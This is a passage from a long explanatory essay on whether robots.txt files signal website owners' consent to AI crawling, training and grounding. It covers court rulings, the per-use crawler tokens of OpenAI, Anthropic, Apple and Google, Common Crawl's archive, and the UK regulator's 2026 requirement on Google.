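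The federal district court in Manhattan reached the opposite conclusion in *AP v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater's crawlers collected news articles, and Meltwater sent excerpts to its paying subscribers. The excerpts from the Associated Press (AP) articles in the case ranged from 4.5% to 61% of the text. Meltwater had taken these articles from the websites of news organisations that had licences to publish AP's stories. It argued that AP had given it an implied licence by not requiring those organisations to block crawlers with robots.txt.

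The court found no licence. A licence required at least a "meeting of the minds" between the owner and the copier, and AP and Meltwater had had almost no contact. Meltwater's argument would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying, when the law requires the copier to show that it had permission. It would also have licensed every crawler, whether its operator used the text openly or inside a closed subscription service. Meltwater offered no evidence that an owner could use robots.txt to specify which uses, or how much copying, it permits.

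The New York court also considered what AP would have to do in practice if the argument were accepted. AP was selling licences to crawl its stories, so each time its list of customers changed, every website that carried the stories would have had to update its robots.txt. The sites could instead have admitted all crawlers except those on a list of unwelcome ones. The court doubted that any site could keep such a list accurate, and this was a decade before site owners began adding dozens of AI crawlers to their files.

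The court distinguished *Field* and *Parker* because the authors in those cases knew that the search engines would honour the no-archive tag and remove stored copies on request. Meltwater had not offered to remove anything. Although it in effect treated the absence of a robots.txt block as permission to crawl, it reserved the right to ignore a block.

An AI company that relied on *Field* today would need to show that a site owner knew the crawler collected training data, knew how to refuse, and chose not to. It could probably show this for some large publishers, but not for millions of sites by pointing to their robots.txt files, because the evidence of what Field and Parker knew was their own admissions. AI training also resembles Meltwater's closed service more than a "Cached" link, because a site owner cannot see it happening on a search results page. All three cases are trial-court decisions,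 which do not bind other courts, and none of them concerns AI training.

### Harder cases

#### A site with no file

A crawler may treat a site with no robots.txt file as open, whether the owner chose that or has never heard of the file. Parker's site and a beginner's site would both return a "not found" error. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found no valid file on about a quarter of the misinformation sites they checked, compared with fewer than 4% of the reputable news sites. Hingle and Knodel reported in 2025 that the IETF group working on AI preferences had decided that the meaning of a missing signal was outside its scope, so each AI company has to decide for itself what a missing signal means.

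#### A file the hosting company wrote

Suppose the bakery's hosting company supplies a robots.txt file that admits every crawler, and the owner has never opened it. The company could consent on the owner's behalf if the owner had authorised it to, but paying a company to keep a website running does not obviously give it that authority. The case for consent would be stronger if the company had explained the setting when the bakery signed up and asked whether to change it, much as Simmons's board was asked.

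The same doubt applies to refusals. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, scheduled a change for 15 September 2026. For websites that joined from that day, it would block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising. An owner who leaves this default alone has not clearly refused AI training, just as the bakery has not clearly accepted it. The two cases differ in practice, though, because an owner can lift a block later but cannot take a page out of a trained model.

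#### A photographer on somebody else's platform

A website's operator writes its robots.txt file and may admit crawlers that the people whose work appears on the site would refuse. A photographer who posts her pictures on a social network, for example, cannot edit the network's file. AP was in a similar position. Its stories appeared on other organisations' websites, and the New York court noted that AP's licences did not allow those organisations to license the stories to anyone else. If a newspaper has no authority to let a crawler's operator republish an AP story, it cannot give that permission by leaving the crawler unblocked.

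The platform could record its members' wishes in robots.txt, with a Disallow line for each profile whose owner objects. But on a large network the file would soon pass the length at which crawlers may stop reading.

In March 2025 the social network Bluesky proposed letting members record in their own accounts whether they allow four kinds of reuse, according to Fediverse Report: generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving, and "bridging" of posts to other networks. Like robots.txt, the settings would depend on others choosing to respect them. Some members were furious because they saw the plan as a retreat from Bluesky's promise not to train AI on their posts. One wrote "Oh, hell no!", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* notes that a significant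 number of members had left X, formerly Twitter, because it trained AI models on what they wrote.

The writer Molly White thought the anger was misplaced because outsiders were already collecting Bluesky posts, and the proposal would at least give members a way to object. White worried instead that the proposal relied on the goodwill of those outsiders, some of whom had already ignored robots.txt.

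The proposal would have solved the photographer's problem of authority by giving her the choice, but it left the problem of how to interpret silence. Each setting would start as "undefined", and anyone who wanted the data would decide what that meant. Fediverse Report points out that most people never change a default, so the organisations collecting posts would end up deciding for most members. Bluesky had a reason to avoid choosing for them, since the settings would also apply to people who use the same underlying network through other companies' apps. Still, "undefined" accurately records that somebody has not answered, which an open robots.txt file does not do.

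A simple yes or no to generative AI may also be too coarse. In a 2026 post about the proposal, ngerakines points out that accepting grounding but opposing training is a different position from refusing everything. Bluesky's current documentation, *Visibility preferences*, describes two settings, one for hiding posts from recommendation feeds and one for hiding them from logged-out visitors, but neither concerns AI training.

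#### An Allow line from before generative AI

Field's robots.txt file is a useful example of an old permission because a court recorded why he wrote it. In 2004 he allowed all robots so his site would appear in search results. If the same file were still in place, it would allow GPTBot to crawl the whole site, although his stated reason had nothing to do with training a language model.

An operator could reply that the owner has had since 2023 to change the file. That is a fair point if the owner has followed the news about AI crawlers, and it gets a little stronger with each year of inaction. But it doesn't apply to pages that a crawler copied before the owner could have known about the new use, or to unmaintained sites, whose files will continue to allow crawlers for as long as the sites stay online.

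### The view that public pages need no permission

Many people think there is no need to ask whether an unblocked crawler has consent, because anyone who puts a page on the open web has invited everyone to read it, and a program may read it as freely as a person. On this view, considerate operators follow robots.txt as a courtesy, but an operator that ignores it owes no one an explanation.

There are good reasons to let crawlers in by default. The web would hardly work if every reader had to ask first, and the Nevada court accepted that Google could not personally contact every site owner. Hingle and Knodel also list research that has depended on the nonprofit Common Crawl's open crawls, including monitoring of online censorship and phishing. These reasons don't show that every site has agreed to be crawled, and defenders of the default don't need to claim that.

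A December 2025 ruling supports part of the courtesy view. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler kept visiting its sites after it had disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt, and sued under a law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. The court dismissed that claim. It held that the file's directives are "merely requests", which a crawler can get past by "impertinently disregarding" them, as quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog. Courthouse News reports that the judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

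Not everyone accepts that leaving a crawler unblocked counts as consent. Trustworthy AI's *Contextual integrity*, a set of course slides from 2025, compares scraping unsecured data to taking things from an unlocked house. The comparison correctly distinguishes being able to reach something from being entitled to use it, but it is unfair in one respect, because a website still has its data after a crawler copies it.

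The courtesy view is therefore more convincing about reading a site than about how the material is used afterwards. A library visitor may read any book on the open shelves, but that does not settle whether they may photocopy a whole book or sell extracts. The New York court reasoned similarly that a crawler's operator needs no licence from the site if its use is fair, and that a site's failure to block the crawler does not create a licence if the use is unfair.

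Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* described the *Meltwater* decision as worrying for ordinary search engines, which also copy pages from sites that have not blocked them. Search engines can still argue fair use, as Google did successfully against Field, but they have to win that argument on its merits. The same goes for AI training. If crawling public pages requires no permission, the bakery's open robots.txt file gave OpenAI no new rights, and OpenAI must justify the training in some other way.

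## Why a rule about a crawler does not settle how its copies are used

A site owner who writes a deliberate and correctly spelt robots.txt rule has decided which crawler may fetch which pages. The crawler's operator decides how to use the copies afterwards, and can find new uses for them without any change to the file.

### The gap in simple notation

Take one operator and its crawlers. Let R(k, p) stand for the result of the file's rules for token k and path p, so that R(GPTBot, /sourdough.html) is either "allow" or "disallow". Let U(k, t) stand for the set of uses that the operator assigns to token k at time t, such as search indexing or AI training. The uses that the operator can make of page p at time t without breaking a rule in the file are then:

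```
A(p, t) = the union of U(k, t) over every token k with R(k, p) = allow
```

The site owner decides which crawler tokens robots.txt allows, and the operator decides how the copies collected under each token are used. Even if nobody edits the file, the range of uses that comply with it grows whenever the operator gives an allowed token a use that none of its other allowed tokens had. Complying with robots.txt doesn't make a use lawful or mean that the owner agreed to it.

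Apple's crawler shows how this happens. According to PPC Land, a trade publication about online marketing, a developer named Jan Moesen noticed an unidentified crawler visiting from Apple's network addresses in November 2014. In May 2015 Apple confirmed that the crawler, Applebot, worked for products including Siri and Spotlight Suggestions. In a July 2024 paper, Apple confirmed a second use by stating that pages from Applebot had gone into the training data for its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features. In June 2026 Apple added grounding to Applebot's documentation. According to the new passage, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, Apple may use crawled pages to give its models up-to-date context when they write answers.

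Suppose the bakery allowed Applebot in 2015 and has not changed its robots.txt file since. The rule for /sourdough.html has been "allow" for eleven years. In 2015, Apple used the pages Applebot collected only for search. It now uses them for search, training and grounding, so the same rule opens the page to three uses instead of one. Apple lets owners refuse the two newer uses, but the bakery would have to find out about them, then add a robots.txt rule for one and a tag in its pages for the other.

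### What Google said in October 2026

Google described the standard in much the same way in a video, *What can you actually put in a robots.txt?*, part of a series in which Gary Illyes and Cherry Prommawin of Google answer questions left over from the company's events. Southern reported Illyes's position that robots.txt covers crawling and not AI training. Drawing on the video, Schwartz (2026) told site owners in *Google Explains robots.txt Rules For AI Crawlers, Emojis, International URLs & More* that keeping an AI crawler away from a page is different from telling a company not to train on content it already has.

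Illyes told viewers that the protocol's rules apply to AI training crawlers as well as to search engines' crawlers. On his account, though, the standard does not govern copies that OpenAI made last year or obtained from somebody else.

RFC 9309 supports him, because its Allow and Disallow lines take only a path. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* similarly says the file tells crawlers which addresses they can access, mainly so that they don't overload the site. If robots.txt doesn't cover use, a company cannot cite an Allow line as permission to train a model, and an owner cannot cite a Disallow line as a ban on using old copies.

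However, operators have added their own rules about use on top of the standard. Google offers a token, Google-Extended, that has no crawler of its own and controls some uses of content in Google's AI models. OpenAI treats a refusal of GPTBot as a refusal of training. The companies define these meanings in their help pages, so an owner who wants to know what a rule will do has to read those pages as well as the standard.

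### One token for each use

The usual workaround is for the crawler's operator to give each use its own robots.txt token. Fox lists four uses of a site's content that its owner can control separately: training, web search indexing, AI answers built from a search index, and visits that a user or an AI agent triggers during a chat. The table shows how three companies handle them.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apple |
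|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Applebot-Extended |
| Search indexing | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Applebot |
| AI answers built from indexed pages | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | A "nosnippet" tag in the page |
| Fetching a page at a user's request | ChatGPT-User, though robots.txt may not apply | Claude-User | No token listed |

OpenAI has a fourth program, OAI-AdsBot, which checks the pages that ads on ChatGPT link to. OpenAI says that the program visits only pages submitted as ads and that the company does not use the data to train its foundation models.

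With separate tokens, the bakery can ask to appear in ChatGPT's search answers and stay out of OpenAI's training data:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

U(OAI-SearchBot, t) contains search and U(GPTBot, t) contains training. The robots.txt file allows only OAI-SearchBot, so A contains search but not training. The workaround succeeds as long as each operator keeps its tokens' uses separate.

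Anthropic follows the same pattern. It says that blocking Claude-SearchBot may make a site less visible in search results, and that blocking Claude-User stops Claude from retrieving the site's pages to answer a question. Anthropic recommends refusing its crawlers in robots.txt instead of blocking their network addresses, because a blocked crawler can't read the file. A firewall can keep ClaudeBot out, but Anthropic can't learn from it how the owner wants existing copies to be used.

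Apple's arrangement is different because one crawler, Applebot, collects the pages for every use. Apple explains that Applebot-Extended "does not crawl webpages" and only determines how Apple may use the data Applebot has crawled. Apple may train on the sourdough page only if R(Applebot, /sourdough.html) and R(Applebot-Extended, /sourdough.html) are both "allow". If the bakery disallows only Applebot-Extended, Applebot will keep visiting as before and the server log will look the same.

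Refusing Applebot-Extended also does not stop Apple from using a page as context for AI answers (grounding). To keep a page out of Siri's AI answers, the owner has to add the "nosnippet" tag to it, which also removes the page's short description from Apple's search results. If a publisher marks a paywalled article as not free to access, the article can still appear in search, but Apple will not use it for grounding. The publisher still has to refuse Applebot-Extended to keep the article out of training.

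A site owner could get all of this right for Apple and still have done nothing about OpenAI or Anthropic. The three companies together use nine robots.txt names, and each company defines its own names in its documentation.

### Tokens that change meaning or arrive late

An operator can redefine a token after site owners have written rules for it. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* compares two versions of OpenAI's documentation. In the older version, OpenAI introduced its robots.txt tags as applying to all three listed programs, including ChatGPT-User. The corresponding passage in the newer version mentions only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, which an industry observer took to mean that ChatGPT-User would no longer comply with robots.txt. A site that had disallowed ChatGPT-User still had the same rule in its file, but OpenAI no longer promised to follow it.

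The same revision introduced the passage about using a single crawl for both search and training. According to PPC Land, this matched what site operators had already seen in their logs, where several OpenAI bots sometimes visited in response to one prompt. The change didn't add to the uses an owner had allowed, since OpenAI shares a crawl only if the owner allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. But the owner can no longer tell from the bot's name in the log what OpenAI wanted the page for. If the bakery later blocks GPTBot but still allows OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI will go on collecting the same pages, and the bakery will have to trust it not to use them for training.

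Some operators do not define their tokens at all. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startups' websites on 7 October 2026. More sites refused Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, than any other training crawler. Mehri and colleagues note that ByteDance has no documentation for it, and they used a community list to classify it as a training crawler. A site owner who writes a rule for Bytespider is relying on other people's guesses about U(Bytespider, t).

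A token may also appear only after the operator has collected the pages. Apple introduced Applebot-Extended in June 2024, more than nine years after it confirmed that Applebot existed. The next month, Apple confirmed in a paper that it had trained models on pages Applebot had collected. Preparing the data and training a large model takes months, so Apple had almost certainly fetched most of those pages before owners had a token for refusing this use. Owners could have disallowed Applebot altogether, but they would have lost their place in Siri and Spotlight, and they had no particular reason to think Apple would train models on their pages.

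A new token also has permission on any site whose wildcard group doesn't refuse it, because no robots.txt file names it yet. According to PPC Land, a site that has never named Applebot-Extended has allowed Apple to train on its content by default.

Few sites used the new token at first. In August 2024 the companies Originality AI and Dark Visitors found that 6% to 7% of high-traffic websites were blocking it. Ben Welsh, a data journalist, found that 294 of 1,167 news sites, most of them in English, were blocking it. That was about a quarter, while 53% of the same sites were blocking OpenAI's crawler. The likelier explanation seems to be that many publishers had not heard of the two-month-old token, though some may have been happier to supply Apple than OpenAI.

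Two years later, naming AI crawlers was still unusual outside publishing. Mehri and colleagues found that 467 of their 569 sites named none of the 14 AI tokens they counted. Only 18 sites blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those allowed all the AI search crawlers, which is the choice separate tokens are meant to offer. The other owners may have known about this choice. Startups want people to find them, and their sites are mostly marketing and documentation, which they may be glad to see in a language model. The researchers work for a company that sells measurements of businesses' visibility in AI answers, although they fixed their method before collecting the data.

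Even a company with Google's resources has to list crawlers individually. In November 2026, Google's own robots.txt file named 41 AI crawlers to keep them out of Google Maps (Rijo, 2026, *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*). Someone at Google will have to notice each new crawler and decide whether to add it.

Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has been gradually introducing support across its services for a general "no AI training" signal, which lets owners refuse training without naming its crawler, ClaudeBot. Rules that name ClaudeBot still take priority over the signal. If the bakery once allowed ClaudeBot everywhere and now adds the signal without deleting that group of rules, Anthropic will follow the older permission. An owner who switches to the signal therefore needs to search the file for old ClaudeBot rules.

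### Copies that the crawler has already made

A new Disallow line affects only a crawler's future requests. It does not remove the copies that the crawler's operator already holds. The operator can put all of those copies to any of the crawler's current uses, including copies of pages it fetched when the crawler had far fewer uses.

Suppose the bakery publishes 100 pages a year for five years. A crawler fetches each page once, in the year it appears, and obeys robots.txt throughout. At the end of the fourth year, the owner learns that the crawler's operator trains AI models, and disallows the crawler in robots.txt. The crawler already has 400 pages by then, so the refusal only blocks it from the fifth year's 100 pages, or 20% of the total. If the owner had refused after year s, the refusal would have blocked the crawler from 100 × (5 − s) pages, which is 400 after the first year and none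 after the fifth.

Real crawlers often refetch pages they already have. If this one fetched the whole site every year, it would make 100 requests in the first year, 200 in the second, and so on, for a total of 1,500 over five years. A refusal after year four would prevent 500 of them, a third of the total. But 400 of those 500 would have been for pages the operator already held, so the refusal would still keep only 100 pages from the operator. Because the crawler's visits would stop, the refusal would look complete in the server log.

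How much the other 400 pages matter depends on how they are used. A search engine that can no longer visit the bakery has a good reason to drop its old copies, because it could otherwise send people to pages that may have changed or disappeared. That reason doesn't apply to somebody training a language model, since advice on feeding a sourdough starter is as useful for training four years after publication as on the first day.

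Operators' documentation differs on whether a refusal covers existing copies. Anthropic says that restricting ClaudeBot signals that a site's "future materials" should be excluded from its training datasets, so the restriction does not cover pages already collected. OpenAI's wording about GPTBot has no such limit, and an owner could reasonably take it to include pages that GPTBot collected earlier, but OpenAI does not promise to remove them. Apple's Applebot-Extended token would be the easiest to apply to old copies because it governs use, not fetching, but Apple doesn't explain whether a new rule covers pages that Applebot fetched before the owner wrote it. The IETF's draft on usage preferences ties a preference to the time of fetching.

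Before each training run, an operator could voluntarily check the current robots.txt file of every site in its collection and leave out the pages that the file now disallows. The bakery's refusal would then keep all 500 pages out of the next model, though not out of earlier ones.

The Internet Archive used to do something similar with its public archive. When a site's current robots.txt file disallowed the Archive's crawler, the Archive hid its old copies of the site too. This caused problems when domain names changed hands. After a business closed, the new holder of its domain would often put up a placeholder page with a robots.txt file that disallowed everything, and years of the old site's history vanished from public view. This was one of the Archive's reasons for giving up on robots.txt in 2017. The objection is weaker for AI training data, because mistakenly excluding one site hardly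 affects a model.

Stored copies also help explain why blocking has a limited effect on AI answers. In April 2026 the marketing company BuzzStream found that blocking AI crawlers rarely stops AI systems from citing a publisher's work. According to PPC Land, this is because the systems can use older indexes or search results without fetching the page directly. An owner who tests a new block by asking a chatbot about the site may well conclude that the crawler is ignoring the rule, when the answer came from a copy made before the rule existed.

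### Common Crawl

Some crawler operators give their copies away. The nonprofit foundation Common Crawl runs a crawler, CCBot, that has collected billions of web pages for an archive anyone can use. Skrenta, its executive director, says its goal since 2007 has been to make an open archive of the web freely available to "researchers, educators, journalists, and developers". A site can refuse CCBot by name in robots.txt, as it can any other crawler.

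The operators of most crawlers decide what to do with the pages, but everyone who downloads CCBot's archive decides separately, so U(CCBot, t) includes everything they are doing with it at time t. In its response to a British government consultation on copyright and AI, Common Crawl said people have used the data to study language processing and web analytics, teach students, follow trends in public health and support disaster relief. An owner who wants to help with disaster relief but not with AI training cannot express that in a rule for CCBot, because the same download serves both.

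Website owners seem to regard CCBot mainly as an AI crawler. Thirteen of the startup sites that Mehri and colleagues studied blocked it, slightly more than the 11 that blocked GPTBot, and the researchers also counted it as a training crawler. But Common Crawl describes CCBot as the crawler for an archive that other people use for many purposes, including training.

The journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic on 4 November 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon had all trained language models on Common Crawl's archive, as quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. Several of these companies offer site owners a token for refusing their own training crawlers. If the bakery's owner disallows GPTBot and ClaudeBot but has never heard of CCBot, the bakery's pages can still reach OpenAI and Anthropic through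 the archive. A broad reading of OpenAI's promise about GPTBot would rule this out for OpenAI, but the company's crawler documentation doesn't mention data from other collectors.

It is hard to call this a change of purpose on Common Crawl's part, because its stated goal has stayed the same and it always meant to supply developers. An owner who looked up CCBot in 2012 could have learned that strangers would receive copies of the site and do as they liked with them, but not that a few of those strangers would become some of the world's most valuable companies by building products that answer readers' questions directly. The uses of the copies grew while the bakery's file stayed the same.

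#### The dispute with publishers

Reisner's article made the more serious accusation that Common Crawl had "opened a back door" for AI companies to train on paywalled news articles, and that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers about this and hiding what its archives contained. PPC Land notes that Common Crawl says on its website that it collects freely available content without going behind paywalls, but Reisner found millions of articles in the archive that readers normally have to pay for.

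Common Crawl replied the same day. Skrenta called the accusation of lying untrue and said the article misrepresented how the foundation works. PPC Land quotes him as saying that the foundation "communicates honestly with publishers who contact us". He also said it had always operated in good faith and in public view. The archive is public in that anyone can download it and search for a publisher's articles, but this answers only part of the complaint, because a publisher that asked for its articles to be removed would also want to know whether they had been.

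MediaPost reports that Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association for publishers, accused Common Crawl of "failing to honor our opt outs to remove content already taken". Coffey also wanted Common Crawl to tell its users that they may not use the articles commercially without express permission.

Common Crawl launched an Opt-Out Registry in 2025, and Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that it is still refining the registry with feedback from the community. According to Playwire, an advertising company that works with publishers, the registry lets them ask for exclusion from future crawls. In the example of the bakery, that gives the same result as a Disallow line written at the end of year four. It protects the 100 pages still to come and leaves up to 400 in the archive. (The true number would probably be lower, because Common Crawl doesn't capture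 every page of every site.)

Playwire also reports the Alliance's objection that the registry contains no instructions for developers who use the archive. It does not prohibit AI training, and it has no means of enforcement. Even without enforcement, Common Crawl could publish a machine-readable list of the sites that had opted out, so that developers who wanted to respect those decisions could remove the sites' pages from older downloads. Whether a dataset publisher owes website owners that much depends partly on who is responsible for later uses.

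Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* takes a more favourable view of the archive. It credits Common Crawl with making AI research more transparent and helping researchers and smaller companies build language models that only the largest firms could otherwise afford. It is more critical of developers, who are not always open about how they use and filter the data. One suggestion is that Common Crawl should require users to credit it, which would at least let website owners find out which models had used the archive.

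Deleting pages from the archive would keep them only from people who have not downloaded them yet. Google researchers made C4, the training collection mentioned earlier, by cleaning up Common Crawl's snapshot of the web from April 2019, and other developers have since downloaded it and trained models on it. If the bakery's sourdough page was in that snapshot, it is still in their copies of C4, even if the owner disallowed CCBot in 2023, joined the registry in 2025 or persuaded Common Crawl to delete the original.

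## When a search engine adds AI uses to its crawler

Common Crawl shares its copies with others, but a crawler's operator can also find new uses for copies it doesn't share. Google is the most important example. Site owners let its crawler, Googlebot, copy their pages so that people could find them through Google Search. Since 2024, Google has also used those copies to write AI answers at the top of the search results. Until June 2026, a site could not refuse this use without damaging its place in ordinary search.

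### One crawler for search and AI

Google introduced its first control aimed at AI, the robots.txt token Google-Extended, in 2023. Like Applebot-Extended, the token has no crawler of its own and governs only how Google may use pages it has crawled. According to PPC Land (2026), it covers the training of future Gemini models, Google's main family of AI models. It also covers grounding in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, and in Vertex AI, a service for developers.

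Suppose the bakery's owner writes:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot still visits the sourdough page, and the page keeps its place in the search results because Google does not use the token in ranking. The owner could easily believe this file keeps the page out of all of Google's AI products.

Google treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Search, so disallowing Google-Extended did not stop either of them from using a page. AI Overviews are summaries that an AI model writes above the ordinary links. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024, after a year of tests under the name Search Generative Experience (SGE). About a year later it added AI Mode, in which people search by holding a conversation.

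Google's *AI features and your website* explains that these features may run several related searches to answer one question, collecting pages from the results while composing the answer. For example, a question about why a sourdough starter smells of vinegar might lead to searches on feeding schedules and room temperature. A page can appear as a supporting link if it is in Google's index and Google is allowed to show a snippet, the short extract below a search result. Most pages in ordinary search therefore qualified for AI answers without their owners doing anything more.

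If the bakery allowed Googlebot to crawl the page around 2010, R(Googlebot, /sourdough.html) has been "allow" ever since. U(Googlebot, t) contained search indexing in 2010, and by mid-2024 it also contained grounding for AI Overviews. Google argues that the robots.txt rules for Googlebot are the right control for both uses because AI is "integral to how Search functions".

### The price of refusing

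An owner could keep a page out of AI Overviews by disallowing Googlebot, but that also removed the page's text from search. Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times's director of public policy, called this an "unenviable choice" in 2024 (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*). A publisher could either disappear from a search engine that more than 90% of the British population uses or let Google keep taking its content without payment. Leaving Googlebot unblocked was therefore weak evidence of consent.

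Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's figure that Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic. Cloudflare also estimates that Google has access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies, because sites that block those companies' crawlers still allow Googlebot. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for controlling crawlers, but few dispute that most sites need Google more than they need any AI company.

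The less drastic method was the "nosnippet" tag, which keeps a page in the search results but out of AI Overviews. The tag also removes the extract from the page's ordinary search result, so searchers have less reason to click it.

In 2019 Google described an experiment in which it cut down the previews of news articles in its search results. Traffic to news publishers fell by 45% even when the results still showed a title, the address and video thumbnails. Google published this figure to argue against legislation meant to support journalism, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. But a single site that gave up its previews while its competitors kept theirs might lose more traffic than the average publisher in the experiment.

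### What the search trial revealed

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a US federal judge, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. He held a second trial in spring 2025 to decide the remedy. The evidence included Google's internal discussion of whether to give publishers more choice.

Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, had prepared slides on the subject in April 2024, a month before AI Overviews launched. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) counts six options. They included:

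- Change nothing, and leave dissatisfied publishers to withdraw from the index. The slides called this "likely unstable".
- Let publishers stop AI Overviews from displaying their content, while Google still trained on it.
- Let publishers use "nosnippet" to limit grounding as well as display.
- Let publishers refuse grounding separately. The slides marked this as a "hard red line".

Bindra recommended the "nosnippet" option, which let publishers refuse grounding only if they also gave up the extracts under their ordinary links. The option that Google ruled out would have let them refuse grounding and keep the extracts.

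Part of the reason was technical. According to a Bloomberg report republished as NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, Google concluded that giving publishers a choice would make training AI models in search too complicated. Bindra also advised colleagues not to tell publishers that "nosnippet" opted them out of grounding, because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation". Bindra said Google should "silently update" its rules with "no public announcement".

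Publishers hoped to earn money from grounding too. Brooke Hartley Moy, whose company Infactory works with publishers, told Bloomberg that publishers had lost one of their main bargaining chips because Google could already ground its answers in their pages without paying.

Google replied that the document was "an early-stage list of options" and did not reflect feasibility or actual decisions. That is a fair caution about the options Google dropped, but it is less convincing about the one Bindra recommended because, as Tobitt points out, Google was telling publishers by November 2024 to use "nosnippet" if they wanted to stay out of AI Overviews.

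#### Training on content that publishers had withheld

The trial also showed how little Google-Extended covered. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, testified on 2 May 2025 that the opt-out from training applied only to DeepMind's work. According to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* (2025), a Justice Department lawyer then asked whether Google's search organisation, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search."

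The lawyer then produced an internal document from August 2024, which showed that Google had removed 80 billion of its 160 billion tokens of text because publishers had opted out. A token here is a short piece of text that a model processes, unlike a token in robots.txt. Mehta asked whether opt-outs accounted for half of the total, and Collins confirmed that they did.

The figure is a share of text, so it does not mean that half of all websites had refused. A few large publishers with long archives could account for much of it. Collins established only that the search organisation could train on the withheld text, not how much of it the organisation used. Still, a publisher that disallowed Google-Extended in 2023 had refused training by only one part of Google, while another part could take the same pages from Googlebot's copies. The publisher could reasonably have thought it was refusing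 AI training by Google as a whole.

### How AI answers affect visits

AI answers can cost a site visitors even if it stays in the results. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults and captured 68,879 Google searches. Chowdhury summarises what it found:

| What people did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
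| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked through to a site, from either the summary or the search results, in at most 9% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems judge that one would add something to the ordinary results, so the searches that produced summaries were different from those that didn't. Someone who wants to know how many grams are in an ounce, for example, may not click a link even without a summary. Pew also did not capture the summaries its participants saw. It reran their searches later to find out which ones produced a summary, and some of the results may have changed by then.

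A later study addressed the main weakness in this comparison by using random assignment. It included 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, according to PPC Land. AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8% and increased the number of searches without a click by 34.5%, while ad clicks stayed level. Pew's fall from 15% to 8% is a drop of about 47%, so the two studies roughly agree. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, reported a 58% lower click rate for the top-ranked page when an AI Overview appears, but this is also a correlation.

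Google says that clicks from results pages with AI Overviews are of higher quality because the visitors are more likely to spend longer on the site, but its guide gives no figures. Both sides could be right if fewer people click and those who do are more interested. Losing casual readers from other countries may hardly affect a bakery that sells bread in one town, but it would immediately reduce the income of a recipe site that earns money each time it shows an advertisement.

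### The UK requirement and Google's new control

The United Kingdom was the first country to give publishers a legal right to separate the two uses. On 10 October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This let the CMA set rules for that part of Google's business, and it imposed the first rule on 3 June 2026.

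The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls to keep content it crawls for search out of both the training and grounding of its generative AI. The requirement covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, as well as products outside search such as the Gemini app and Vertex AI. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes the bakery.

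Google must not lower a site's ranking in ordinary search results for using the controls. It must also explain how it uses search content in AI, give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to attribute that content clearly.

Most of these duties came into force on 3 December 2026, and the requirement is due to last until October 2030. From 3 March 2027 Google must also let publishers opt individual pages out of grounding in search. The controls must cover AI output that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, but need not cover output shown to people elsewhere.

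The requirement does little about old copies. According to the CMA's reasons for the decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google need not remove content from a model if the publisher opted out after Google had added it. Google may not get around a refusal by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. But it may use open datasets, which the CMA allows because they are available to everyone.

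#### What the Search Console control does

Google announced its own control on the day of the CMA's decision, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The control is a setting in Search Console, the service owners use to manage how their sites appear in Google Search. It lets them exclude a site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Google does not use this choice to rank the site in the rest of Search.

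Google first offered the control to some website owners in the UK and said it would extend it worldwide after testing. In July 2026, its help page, *Search generative AI control*, still described the control as available to a subset of owners. Every site is included by default. An exclusion usually takes effect within a day or two, though some content may take longer to disappear. An owner can also register a folder as a separate "property" with its own setting, so the bakery could exclude /recipes/ and leave its opening hours available for AI answers.

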